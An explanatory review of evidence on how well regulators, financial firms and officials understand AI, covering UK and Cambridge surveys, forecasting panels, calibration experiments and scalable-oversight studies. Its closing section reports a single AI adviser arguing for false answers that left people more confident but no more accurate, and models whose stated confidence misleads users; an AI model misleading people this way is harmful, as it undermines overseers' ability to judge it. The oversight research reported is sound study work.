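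For the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), 118 firms described how well they understood all the AI technologies in their operations, whether built or bought. Among firms that used AI or planned to within three years, 46% reported only partial understanding and 34% complete understanding. The regulators attributed the partial understanding largely to third-party models, which firms understood less well than their own.

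About 100 of the 118 firms (85%) used AI or planned to use it, so each percentage point of this group represents roughly one firm. About 12 of the 100 did not use AI yet, which may explain some of the 20% that reported neither partial nor complete understanding. Each firm also gave a single answer for all its uses of AI. The median firm had nine, but the median was 39 among large UK banks and 49 among large international banks. A bank with 39 systems could fairly report partial understanding whether it understood 38 of them fully and one not at all, or all 39 slightly.

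The 34% from 2024 and the 77% from 2026 don't show progress, because the surveys asked different questions of different firms. Participation in 2026 was voluntary (Berchem, 2026, *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*), and firms with little grasp of their AI may have been less willing to take part. Most of the detailed findings come from the 105 firms that answered the full survey. Percentages of firms also give a small lender the same weight as a large bank, although ten respondents accounted for 43% of all the AI systems and 62% of the highly material ones.

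Lewis Silkin reports that 94% of the firms had company-wide policies, principles or standards for AI, and 84% had a central forum for governing AI or managing the risks of their models. Anyone who judged the firms' understanding by these arrangements would have missed their weak understanding of outside systems.

### Boards and executives

Executives are often accountable for AI systems that other people in the company understand better. In the 2024 survey, 72% of firms that used or planned to use AI held executive leadership accountable for it. Firms could name more than one group, and 64% named developers and data scientists. The regulators asked about the firm's understanding as a whole, so a firm could truthfully report complete understanding even if its data scientists fully understood the AI and its executives did not.

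Tom Mutton of the Bank of England said in evidence to a UK Parliament committee that the survey suggested "management understanding is imperfect at the moment". He may well be right, but the survey's question about understanding was not specifically about managers.

Deloitte, a consultancy, surveyed nearly 700 directors and executives in dozens of countries for *Governance of AI* (2025), and 66% said their boards had limited or no knowledge or experience of AI, down from 79% in its previous survey. People may be more candid about their board than about themselves, but "limited or no" covers both a board that has never discussed AI and one that knows a fair amount about it. Deloitte also sells advice on AI, so an academic or official survey would be better evidence.

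A board may not need much technical knowledge of its own. According to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026), the FCA considers it good practice for senior managers to take reasonable steps to understand the AI risks in their areas and to seek expertise where they need it. A director who rates their own knowledge as poor but knows when to consult a specialist could oversee AI better than a confident colleague who never consults one.

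### Why self-ratings mislead

People tend to judge their understanding by what comes to mind, which leaves out anything they have never heard of. Tools that seem to explain a system can make this worse. In the 2024 survey, 81% of firms using AI applied some method of explaining its outputs, most often the kind of tool that data scientists over-trusted in the study described earlier. A firm might therefore report complete understanding because it has a chart for every model. The FCA similarly found that some firms assumed their AI's outputs were clear without testing whether customers understood them.

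Respondents may also give the answer that makes them look good, which researchers call social desirability bias. The Bank of England and the FCA published only anonymous totals, but the firms were still describing themselves to the bodies that supervise them. Other respondents may have a reason to report poor understanding, such as an official who wants a larger training budget or a firm that wants regulators to make its suppliers disclose more.

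A harder problem is that people mean different things by "understanding". A township official may mean knowing what a chatbot is for, while an engineer may mean being able to predict when it will fail. The standard can also change within an industry. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that, at meetings in late 2025, participants from financial firms argued that they could no longer feasibly trace how increasingly complex models turn inputs into outputs. Several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what a system can do. If firms adopted that view, many could change their rating from "partial" to "complete" understanding without learning anything new about their systems.

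Learning can also lower a person's self-rating. In an invented example, an official has heard of 30 topics in AI oversight and understands 20 of them, which feels like two-thirds of the subject. After a good training course, the official understands 35 topics but has heard of 100, which feels like about a third, and so reports knowing less. People who evaluate training call this a response shift, and it could make a successful programme for legislators look like a failure.

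How much each of these errors matters depends on what the ratings are for. If all officials overrate themselves by the same amount every year, their average rating is too high, but changes in it are still informative. However, if developers rate themselves more strictly than officials do, the two groups could give themselves the same rating even though the developers know far more. This is a particular problem for surveys that cover several groups, such as the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), which uses answers from regulators, financial firms and AI vendors.

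### Tests of AI literacy

AI literacy is the knowledge and skill needed to use AI and judge it sensibly. Many studies measure it with self-ratings, while fewer use objective tests, in which each question has a correct answer. Researchers build these tests by choosing topics, writing questions, having specialists check them, and trying them out on a sample of people. They then remove questions that are too easy, too hard or ambiguous.

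A common way to choose the questions is to fit a statistical model of how each one behaves. In the two-parameter logistic model, the chance that a person answers correctly is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

where *θ* is the person's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong candidates from weak ones. Someone whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. If *a* is 2, someone one unit more able has an 88% chance, so the question separates the two people well. If *a* is 0.2, the more able person's chance is only 55%, and the question is hardly worth asking.

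The model also lets researchers compare scores across years. They can replace outdated questions each year and use the ones they keep to put both years' scores on the same scale. Repeated questions don't provide this link in a survey of self-ratings, because respondents' standards can change even when the wording stays the same.

Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (2024) used this model in *GLAT* to build a 20-question test of knowledge about generative AI, and tried it on university students. The students' test scores predicted how well they later did on tasks with a chatbot better than their ratings of their own ability did. A good measure of overseers' knowledge would also need to predict their later performance, but deciding whether a company has tested a chatbot properly is a different skill from using one well.

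Evidence from other subjects suggests that self-ratings are usually a weak guide to ability. Zell and Krizan (2014), in *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?*, combined 22 earlier syntheses of research on skills such as languages, sport and medicine. The average correlation between self-ratings and performance was 0.29, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 59% of people who rate themselves in the top half belong there, compared with 50% by chance.

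Zell and Krizan found that people's self-ratings matched their performance more closely when they rated a specific skill and when the task was familiar or simple. Overseeing AI is often neither familiar nor simple, but survey questions can at least be more specific. For example, officials could rate how well they can explain what an audit of a hiring system covered, instead of how well they understand AI.

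Self-ratings can correlate strongly with test scores and still be inaccurate. If ten officials each overestimated their scores by 30 points, the correlation would be perfect, but the survey would greatly overstate how much each of them knew.

Researchers have developed AI literacy tests mostly with students, and there seems to be no published study in which serving legislators or regulators took one. Officials have little to gain from taking part, and a poor score could embarrass them if it leaked. The existing tests also might not suit them, because a general question about how neural networks learn is a poor measure of whether an official can spot a missing safety test. Anyone writing a new test would need to check that its questions work as well for lawyers as for engineers.

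A test for officials could also ask how confident they are in each answer. If they were 80% confident on average but got only 60% right, they would be overconfident by 20 percentage points, which neither a self-rating nor a test score would show alone. Researchers use similar comparisons in experiments on how much people trust AI systems' answers. For overseers, the degree of overconfidence could matter more than the test score, because overconfidence can do more harm than ignorance, as it did in the earlier approval example.

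## The same questions put to regulators, financial firms and AI vendors

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance asked financial regulators, financial firms and the vendors that sell them AI many of the same questions. Its survey recorded what each group worried about, expected and did. It did not test knowledge, though a few of the answers come close to measuring it.

### How the researchers matched the questions

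The Centre ran three web questionnaires in parallel between October 2025 and January 2026. Answers came from 352 financial firms (203 fintechs and 149 traditional institutions such as banks), 146 AI vendors and 130 regulators, including central banks and securities regulators. Respondents included senior managers, technology leads and officials with direct knowledge of their organisation's use of AI.

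The researchers used standard wording where they could and listed which questions corresponded across the three questionnaires. They tailored other questions to each group. For example, firms and regulators described their own obstacles to adopting AI, while vendors described their clients'. Vendors mentioned poor or missing data more often than firms did (66% against 40%). Vendors may see the problem more clearly, firms may be reluctant to admit it, or the vendors' clients may differ from the firms in the survey.

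The groups also differed in their regional mix. The Centre recruited volunteers through partner organisations, direct approaches and LinkedIn. Only 2 of the 130 regulators came from North America, apparently both Canadian, while 56 of the 146 vendors operated there. Emerging and developing economies supplied 61% of the regulators but 47% of the vendors. Some of the differences between regulators and vendors may therefore be regional differences.

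### Which risks each group named

Respondents picked their top five risks from a list of technical risks and their top five from a list of financial risks. For some of the main risks, the table gives the percentage of each group that picked each one.

| Risk | Regulators | Firms | Vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data privacy and protection | 80% | 74% | 65% |
| Hallucinations and unreliable outputs | 70% | 70% | 67% |
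| Cyber and operational resilience | 59% | 46% | 32% |
| Cyber attacks that use or target AI | 57% | 50% | 35% |
| Opaque models that nobody can explain | 56% | 37% | 43% |
| Gaps in governance and control | 50% | 33% | 41% |
| Third-party risk and outsourcing | 43% | 28% | 23% |
| Loss of human oversight | 42% | 55% | 51% |

The groups agreed most closely about hallucinations, which are false model outputs worded as fact. They were furthest apart on cyber and operational resilience, the ability to keep services running through attacks and failures. Regulators were more worried than firms about most of these risks, but less worried about the loss of human oversight. In the survey, that risk included staff forgetting how to do work that AI has taken over.

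Regulators picked more risks overall, which explains part of the pattern. Of the 13 financial risks that the Centre reports, the average regulator picked 4.4, the average firm 3.9 and the average vendor 3.8. If vendors had picked as many risks as regulators, in the same proportions, about 26% of them would have named third-party risk instead of 23%. That would reduce the difference between vendors and regulators by a few points but leave most of it.

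Chance could also produce differences. On third-party risk, 54 of 125 regulators (43.2%) and 32 of 142 vendors (22.5%) picked it, a difference of about 21 points, or 20 in the rounded figures. If both groups were random samples, the 95% margin of error would be

1.96 × √(0.432 × 0.568/125 + 0.225 × 0.775/142) ≈ 0.11,

or 11 points either way. The true difference would then probably lie between 10 and 32 points. The margin would still be about 11 points if all 130 regulators and 146 vendors had answered.

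But the samples were not random, and the formula doesn't account for that. The true difference is larger than 21 points if vendors that take third-party risk seriously were more willing to fill in a survey about AI, and smaller if the regulators who responded were unusually worried about that risk. A larger sample recruited in the same way would reduce the margin of error but wouldn't remove either bias.

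Some of the largest differences in a long list will be flukes. The Centre reports 21 risks for three pairs of groups, which makes 63 comparisons, and about three of them would pass the usual 5% test even if the groups had identical views. The third-party difference is too large to dismiss as a fluke. The difference between regulators and firms on cyber and operational resilience is less certain, at 14 points before rounding with a margin of error of 10.

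### Do different priorities mean different knowledge?

The Cambridge Centre calls vendors' lower concern about cyber risks a "perception gap", which suggests that somebody has misjudged the risks. That may be true, but two parties can agree on the facts and still rank risks differently.

A regulator and a vendor can know the same things and still worry about different risks. Suppose both put the chance of a cloud outage that stops all 50 of a country's banks at 2% a year, and the chance that one bank's lending model goes badly wrong at 30%. The regulator cares about how many banks get into trouble, and it expects 0.02 × 50 = 1 from the outage and 0.3 from the lending model, so it worries more about the outage. The vendor worries more about the lending model, because it built the model and will be blamed if the model fails.

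Respondents' interests complicate the answers about third-party risk in particular, because an AI vendor is itself the third party to a bank or its regulator. A vendor that names this risk is partly calling its own products a danger to its customers, and it may be unwilling to do so even in a confidential survey.

The idea that priorities reveal beliefs is also hard to reconcile with the answers on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the Centre defined as AI that matches humans on all tasks. About half of vendors (51%) and firms (50%) expected AGI by 2030, compared with 28% of regulators. Yet only 5% of vendors named its emergence as a top technical risk, compared with 13% of regulators.

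The difference in expectations also doesn't show which group knows more. The percentages include respondents who said that AGI had already arrived (8% of firms, 7% of vendors and 3% of regulators), so some people probably had a looser definition in mind. Regulators may also be more reluctant to commit themselves. When the Centre asked how AI would affect competition in finance, 52% of regulators said it was too early to tell or that they didn't know, compared with 24% of firms and 13% of vendors. As with the local officials' answers about 2050, answering "don't know" doesn't necessarily indicate ignorance.

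The question of who should be accountable when AI causes harm has even less to do with knowledge. Regulators most often chose the regulated financial institution (38%), compared with only 18% of firms and 16% of vendors. Firms and vendors most often wanted to decide case by case (35% and 39%), and they favoured joint accountability more often than regulators did (22% and 24%, against 9%). Financial regulators generally hold firms responsible for the services they provide, whoever built the AI, so many regulators were endorsing the existing rule. Self-interest explains only some of the other answers, since just 8% of firms wanted vendors to be directly liable.

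Concern is also weak evidence of knowledge. While 54 regulators named third-party risk, only 21 said they collected data on how far firms depend on outside AI suppliers. At least 33 regulators were therefore worried about the risk without reporting any data of their own on it, though they may have been right to worry. Similarly, the agreement about hallucinations could come from all three groups having studied the problem or from their having read the same news stories.

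With a small change, the survey could have partly tested regulators' knowledge. The Centre could have asked regulators to estimate what share of financial firms use OpenAI's models and what share check their AI for bias, then compared the estimates with the firms' own answers (76% and 30%). The firms in the sample are not typical of every country, so a regulator could estimate these figures wrongly and still know its own market well. National surveys could avoid that problem.

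### The closest indicators of knowledge

The data a regulator collects is better evidence of what it can know than its concerns are. Between 114 and 119 regulators answered each item below, and some rows do not add up to 100% because of rounding.

| Subject | Collect data now | Plan to within two years | No plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much AI firms use | 24% | 34% | 43% |
| Dependence on third-party AI | 18% | 37% | 45% |
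| Model risk, data quality and governance | 16% | 41% | 43% |
| AI-related cyber risks and defences | 13% | 43% | 44% |
| Indirect signs of AI adoption | 12% | 28% | 59% |
| AI-driven fraud and disinformation | 9% | 42% | 50% |
| Discrimination, exclusion or systemic bias | 5% | 36% | 59% |
| Market movements linked by AI | 5% | 37% | 57% |

Three-quarters of the regulators had no regular figures on how much AI the firms they supervise were using. The Bank of England and the FCA, which both took part, are unusual in having run several national surveys. Whether a regulator collects such data is a more reliable indicator of its knowledge than a self-rating, because outsiders can check it. The indicator is still imperfect, since regulators may learn a good deal from inspections and conversations instead, and may not know how to interpret the data they do collect.

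Sometimes the firms don't have the information either. Of 263 firms that answered, 65% did not monitor their AI for bias or discrimination. Even if all 89 firms that gave no answer did monitor for it, almost half of the whole sample would not. A regulator that ordered those firms to hand over their figures on bias would get nothing until they started testing. Some may have little to test, for instance if they use AI only to write software, but it would be surprising if that were true of most.

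Explainability is the ability to give people an understandable account of why a model produced a result. The Centre reports that 79% of regulators surveyed called it critical or important to their objectives, while 50% of firms said they used methods for explaining their models. The report's conclusion gives the figure for firms as under a quarter, but this contradicts the detailed results, in which 170 of 340 firms said they used such methods.

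These two percentages come from different questions, so the 29-point difference between them doesn't measure a knowledge gap. A regulator can value explainability without being able to judge an explanation. Firms can also own the tools without understanding their output, as the data scientists described earlier showed. The 23% of firms that answered "unsure" or "not applicable" may be the most informative figure, because a firm that doesn't know whether it uses these methods has a gap in its knowledge of its own systems. However, the published results don't separate the unsure firms from those to which the question didn't apply.

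Vendors also rated their clients' expertise with explainability tools. Of 131 vendors, 11% said their clients had none, 41% said low, 41% moderate and 7% high. Clients can't inflate these ratings as they might their own, and vendors see how clients use the tools. But a vendor that sells training or simpler products benefits if clients seem to need help, and each vendor gave one rating for all its clients. The same method could work for regulators if firms could rate their supervisors' understanding of AI without fear of the consequences.

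Regulators had less practical experience with AI than the firms they oversee. About 20% of regulators had reached the two most advanced stages of adoption, compared with 40% of firms, and 28% of regulators were at least piloting AI agents, compared with 52% of firms. A regulator that has never tried an agent has had less opportunity to see how one fails, though using AI doesn't teach an official how to supervise it.

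Regulators feel most disadvantaged in training. Some 48% named a lack of training as an obstacle to their own adoption of AI, compared with 17% of firms. The gap was smaller for the shortage of AI talent, which 47% of regulators and 41% of firms named. This suggests that firms have similar difficulty hiring specialists but have done more to train their existing staff, or at least think they have.

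The Cambridge Centre also asked regulators what limited their ability to monitor AI in finance, and they cited a lack of expertise much more often than a lack of access. Across richer and poorer countries combined, 68% blamed limited internal expertise or resources and 54% blamed insufficient technical expertise in AI. About a quarter said they had no clear mandate or legal authority, which is a problem of access, and only 8% blamed reluctant or unresponsive firms.

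That result should be treated with some caution, because a regulator that has never asked firms for information has had no chance to learn whether they would provide it. Many of these regulators collected no data on AI at the time, so complaints about access could become more common as they start asking for data.

A few of the survey's questions had answers that could be checked. For example, someone with the firms' names and a good knowledge of the law could work out which rules apply to each firm. Of 333 firms, 216 said that both AI-specific and financial regulation applied to their use of AI, but 193 said that they were not currently subject to any regulatory requirements related to AI. Respondents could tick several options, and these two groups add up to 409, so at least 76 firms must have ticked both. Some may have been answering for different countries, others may not have known which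 rules bind them, or the published figures may contain a mistake.

### Forecasts of the same events

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) put the same questions about the American economy to five groups: academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, the general public, and superforecasters, who have exceptional records of accurate prediction. The policy researchers came from think tanks and research institutions, so they don't make the decisions themselves, although some probably advise the officials who do.

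Respondents forecast economic growth, employment and inequality for 2030 and 2050. They then repeated the forecasts assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress to 2030, and gave the probability of each scenario. If a developer and an official expect different rates of growth, the scenario forecasts make it possible to tell whether they disagree about what AI will be able to do or only about its effects on the economy. Karger and colleagues found that most of the disagreement among experts about the long run was about the economic effects of highly capable AI, not about how soon it would arrive.

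They also found that the differences between groups were small compared with the differences within them. The median respondent in every group forecast annual growth of 2.5%, somewhat above the usual medium-term baseline of 2.0%. Yet the groups wanted different policies. For example, only 13.7% of economists supported a job guarantee, while the public favoured broad measures of that kind. The groups had similar expectations but different priorities, which is one more reason not to infer a knowledge gap from the Cambridge rankings.

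Even on AGI, where the Cambridge survey found a large difference between regulators and firms, most of the disagreement is within each group. If a "yes" counts as 1 and a "no" as 0, and regulators (28% yes) and firms (50% yes) have equal weight, the overall average is 0.39. The total variance, a measure of how much the answers differ, is then 0.39 × 0.61 ≈ 0.238. Each group's average is 0.11 from the overall one, so the variance between the groups is 0.11² ≈ 0.012, or about 5% of the total. Knowing whether a respondent is a regulator or a firm therefore helps little in predicting the answer.

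The expert panel that Murphy and colleagues set up has produced a similar result. *Introducing LEAP* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) reports no systematic differences in the early rounds between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy professionals. But the policy members came from non-governmental organisations, so the result doesn't show that government officials would agree with the other experts.

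Groups with similar averages could also all be wrong, and only scoring their forecasts can reveal this. In the panel's spring 2026 round, members predicted the length of the longest software task that AI would be able to complete with an 80% success rate by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the round had closed, the evaluation group METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was already above the public's median forecast and close to the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

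AI experts also give substantially different forecasts when a question is framed differently, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field. This makes it risky to compare separate surveys. The panel's experts gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, assuming that it arrives this century, while half of the firms in the Cambridge survey expected it by 2030. But the panel's definition included a limit on the cost of running the AI, and its members had to predict when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI existed. The experts and the firms may therefore disagree less about the technology than those dates suggest.

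Researchers can also misread the answers to their own questions, which identical wording for every group would not prevent. In another question, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what percentage of panellists would eventually choose slow, moderate or rapid as the best description of AI progress. It first reported the answers as the probability of each scenario, but the two can differ. If everybody will see the same evidence in 2030, a one-in-four chance of rapid progress could mean a one-in-four chance that nearly all panellists choose "rapid", not that a quarter of them will. The institute later corrected both its report and its announcement.

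None of these forecasting studies reports results for serving officials separately. The closest is *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed more than 100 practitioners in American national security. Most of them put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they found acceptable. Without developers' answers to the same questions, it is unclear whether developers would have given lower or higher numbers. Two of the survey's four authors work at the Forecasting Research Institute, so it should be feasible to ask the practitioners and the institute's expert panel the same questions.

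## Experiments on how well people judge AI systems

Forecasts about AI can take years to check, but an experiment on a particular AI system can produce results the same day. People estimate how likely each of the system's answers is to be right, and researchers compare the estimates with an answer key. The results show whether people can tell when to trust the system, which is a large part of what an overseer needs to know.

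### Calibration and discrimination

A person is well calibrated if the answers they call 90% likely to be right are right about 90% of the time. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far they are from this. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence and find the difference between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin. They then average the differences, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

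ECE = Σₘ (*n*ₘ / *N*) × |confₘ − accₘ|

Here *n*ₘ is the number of answers in bin *m*, *N* is the total number of answers, and confₘ and accₘ are the average confidence and the share of correct answers in that bin.

Suppose someone gives 100 answers with 90% confidence, and 70 are correct. That bin is off by |0.90 − 0.70| = 0.20. If they also give 300 answers with 60% confidence, and 195 (65%) are correct, the second bin is off by 0.05. The expected calibration error (ECE) is then 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.05, or about 0.09. This person was overconfident in the first bin and underconfident in the second, but the ECE does not show the direction of either error.

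A low ECE also doesn't mean that someone can spot mistakes. If a system is right 70% of the time, a person who gives every answer a 70% chance of being right has an ECE of 0, even if they can't tell which answers are wrong. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) therefore distinguishes calibration, which is knowing the average error rate, from discrimination, which is knowing which answers are errors.

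A common measure of discrimination is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose a person rates three correct answers at 90%, 80% and 60%, and two wrong answers at 70% and 50%. There are six ways to pair a correct answer with a wrong one, and the correct answer has the higher rating in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Ratings assigned at random would give an AUC of about 0.5.

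Regulators need good calibration to decide whether to allow a system at all, and good discrimination to decide which of its outputs to check.

### What people think language models know

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) used both measures to compare people's confidence in language models with the models' own confidence. A model's confidence here is the probability it assigns internally to its answer, a number users don't normally see. The calibration gap is the difference between people's expected calibration error (ECE) and the model's.

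The 301 participants lived in the United States, and most had no specialist knowledge of the question topics. Some judged answers that GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2, older models from OpenAI and Google, gave to multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. Others judged short answers that GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, gave to trivia questions. Each participant saw 40 questions with the model's answers, usually with explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

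In the first experiment, 122 participants read the models' ordinary explanations. In the second, the researchers told the models to word their responses as unsure, somewhat sure or sure, and 179 participants read them. The last column of the table covers only responses whose wording matched the model's own confidence.

| Model and measure | Model's own confidence | People, ordinary explanations | People, matched wording |
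|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, ECE | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| PaLM 2, ECE | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| GPT-4o mini, ECE | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| GPT-3.5, AUC | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2, AUC | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o mini, AUC | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

With ordinary explanations, the calibration gap was 0.16 for GPT-3.5, 0.14 for PaLM 2 and 0.02 for GPT-4o mini. People were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' internal probabilities distinguished them much better.

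The small gap for GPT-4o mini is only partly reassuring because the model's own calibration was mediocre. People's own expected calibration error (ECE) matters more to an overseer than the gap.

The choice of questions probably exaggerated people's overconfidence. The researchers picked questions from across the range of model confidence, so difficult questions were more common than usual. GPT-4o mini answered 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions correctly, but only 63% of the 336 in the experiment. A participant who expected the usual 85% would have seemed overconfident by 22 points. This overestimate can't explain the low AUC, because adding the same amount to every rating leaves the AUC unchanged.

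Matching the wording to the model's confidence improved both measures for all three models, but Steyvers and colleagues simulated this improvement. Participants saw the three kinds of wording regardless of the model's confidence, and the researchers afterwards kept only the ratings where the wording matched the confidence. They also chose the cut-offs between low, medium and high confidence that gave the best results on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, GPT-3.5's ECE was 0.203 and its AUC was 0.649, a smaller but still clear improvement.

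Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors. The average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for responses that gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". Participants who rated their expertise in a subject highly were no better at judging GPT-3.5's answers than those who rated it low (their ECEs were 0.289 and 0.292), which is another reason to distrust self-ratings.

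Participants did not answer more accurately when they were better at judging the model. In the multiple-choice experiments, they could replace the model's answer with their own. With GPT-3.5, they scored 51% to the model's 52%, and matching the wording to the model's confidence did not help. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know the right one. The same skill would be more useful to a regulator, who can respond to a doubtful safety claim by asking for more tests without knowing what they will show.

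### Evidence from newer models

There seems to be no exact replication with 2026 models, but several studies have examined parts of the result. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), people answered questions, saw a model's answers and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from 63% to 69%, but their average confidence in their own answers rose from 67% to 78%. In a second group, which also saw the model's confidence, accuracy rose by a similar amount, from 62% to 70%, but confidence rose from 69% to 85%. Showing people an overconfident model's confidence can therefore make them more overconfident.

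Most people can see only the confidence that a model states in words, which is often less reliable than its internal probabilities. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on guessing an author's age. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether the answer was right or tended to be higher when it was wrong. This was one unusual task, and other results are better. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions, and two had more accurate confidence ratings than the human tester. But the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones, so an overseer can't assume that a more capable system gives more reliable warnings about its own mistakes.

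Developers could publish calibration results but rarely do. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 described how training had affected the model's calibration, but later releases did not include this information. Without these figures, outsiders can measure how well people judge a model, but not how much better those people could have done with the information inside it.

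People with some training in a subject can still miss plausible errors. In *Human-AI Interaction* (2026), students judged AI models' solutions to digital circuit problems. No model matched the official solution on any of the first seven questions, but 68% of the students' judgements on those questions labelled a wrong response as correct.

Experts did better in *SciPredict* (2026), which tested whether AI models could predict the results of scientific experiments. The models were more accurate on questions that experts rated as easier and more feasible to predict, while the models' own ratings were a poor guide to their accuracy. This suggests that specialists can anticipate some of an AI system's failures even when its own confidence is uninformative. However, the experts were rating questions in their own sciences, and a regulator may not have anyone with equivalent expertise in AI safety.

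### Choosing between good and bad AI systems

The market experiment mentioned at the beginning, from *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026), measured how people use information about quality. Its 330 participants had to decide whether images of skin showed cancer, whether to approve loan applications and whether hotel reviews were genuine. In each of 30 rounds, they could make the decision themselves or delegate it to one of ten simulated AI systems. They earned 30 coins for every correct decision.

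Good systems were right about 90% of the time and poor ones, called lemons, about 15%. The researchers expected people to be right about 55% of the time on their own. Three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons. Participants knew the number of lemons stayed the same throughout, but the researchers didn't tell them what it was.

Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others saw each system's accuracy score, but a third of the lemons scored high on tests despite being built on poor data. Another 30 people, who faced nine lemons and one good system, saw both accuracy and data quality, which together were enough to identify the good one.

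The table, calculated from these figures, shows how often a delegated decision would be right if people picked at random from the systems that looked best.

| Lemons out of ten | Names only | Accuracy scores | Accuracy and data quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | Not tested |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | Not tested |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 90% |

A typical participant should therefore always have delegated with three lemons and never with nine, unless they could identify the good system. With six, they should have delegated only if they saw accuracy scores.

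People's actual choices were much less sensitive to quality. Participants who saw only names or accuracy scores delegated about 60% of decisions with three lemons, 48% with six and 33% with nine. They overestimated the number of lemons when there were few and underestimated it when there were many. Their estimates did not improve significantly over time, even though they learned after every round whether the decision had been right.

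Accuracy scores had no clear effect on how often people delegated, but they helped people avoid low-quality systems, or "lemons". With three lemons in the market, participants who saw the scores earned 36 more coins per ten rounds than those who saw only names, equivalent to 1.2 more correct decisions. With six lemons, the gain was 24 coins. With nine, it was only 8 coins, which could easily have been chance. The scores were an incomplete disclosure, and they helped least in the nine-lemon market, where people most needed help, because three of the four systems with high scores were lemons.

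The people who saw full information almost always avoided the lemons when they delegated, but they delegated only 58% of their decisions. This cost them an average of 147 coins compared with always delegating, or about five correct decisions out of 30. They may have overrated their own judgement or wanted to stay in control. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a study of decisions made with the help of a language model, found that participants were more confident in themselves than in the model under every condition. Testing Erlei and colleagues' participants on what they had been told about the systems would not have revealed how much they lost by delegating too little.

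The experiment probably makes disclosure look more useful than it would be in practice. The scores were reported honestly, and participants knew how often a lemon would have a high one. Sellers also could not choose what to reveal, and that choice causes much of the difficulty in the theory of disclosure.

### Weaker judges and stronger systems

Scalable oversight researchers study how people, or weaker AI models, can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Their experiments are closer to a regulator's situation because the judge can't simply work out the right answer.

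In the first study in Recchia, Mangat and colleagues' *Confirmation bias* (2025), 192 people answered difficult two-choice questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants were right 55% of the time on their own, while GPT-3.5 was right 75% of the time when asked directly. After talking to the model, participants were right 71% of the time. This closed 16 points of the 20-point gap, but they would have done better by accepting the model's original answers.

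In the second study, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they saw an answer from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received suggestions from GPT-4 about what to check. Accuracy was 73% with the suggestions and 74% without. After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when the answers were wrong.

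Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answers, and they also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main study. With only ten people, this may be luck, but it suggests that an overseer should sometimes look at the evidence before reading the developer's conclusion.

Overseers should have to do better than a rule of always trusting the AI. This is a demanding test, but overall accuracy can hide a useful contribution. In a hypothetical example, an AI gives 75 right answers and 25 wrong ones. A judge who accepts 66 of the right answers and rejects 8 of the wrong ones is correct 74% of the time, while someone who accepts everything is correct 75% of the time. But if accepting a wrong answer carries a penalty of 5 points and rejecting a right one carries a penalty of 1, accepting everything adds up to 125 penalty points and the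 judge's decisions add up to 17 × 5 + 9 = 94. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) accordingly reports how often people accept right answers separately from how often they accept wrong ones.

One possible remedy for misplaced trust is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this in experiments with 507 non-experts. Participants chose between true and false statements about little-known scientific and technological developments. Some then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model. Others questioned a single copy that argued for one answer, which could be the false one.

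Accuracy rose from 41% to 58% among people who read a debate. Among people who heard from only one side, it went from 51% to 49%, even though the single adviser made them more confident. A regulator who hears only from the developer is in a similar position, although a developer might argue for the truth more than half the time.

The advantage of debate over a single adviser is less certain than the rise in accuracy within the debate group. The people who read debates happened to start with lower accuracy, so they had more room to improve. The published percentages are consistent with groups of 92 and 80 people. With groups of that size, the 9-point difference in final accuracy would have a margin of error of about 15 points.

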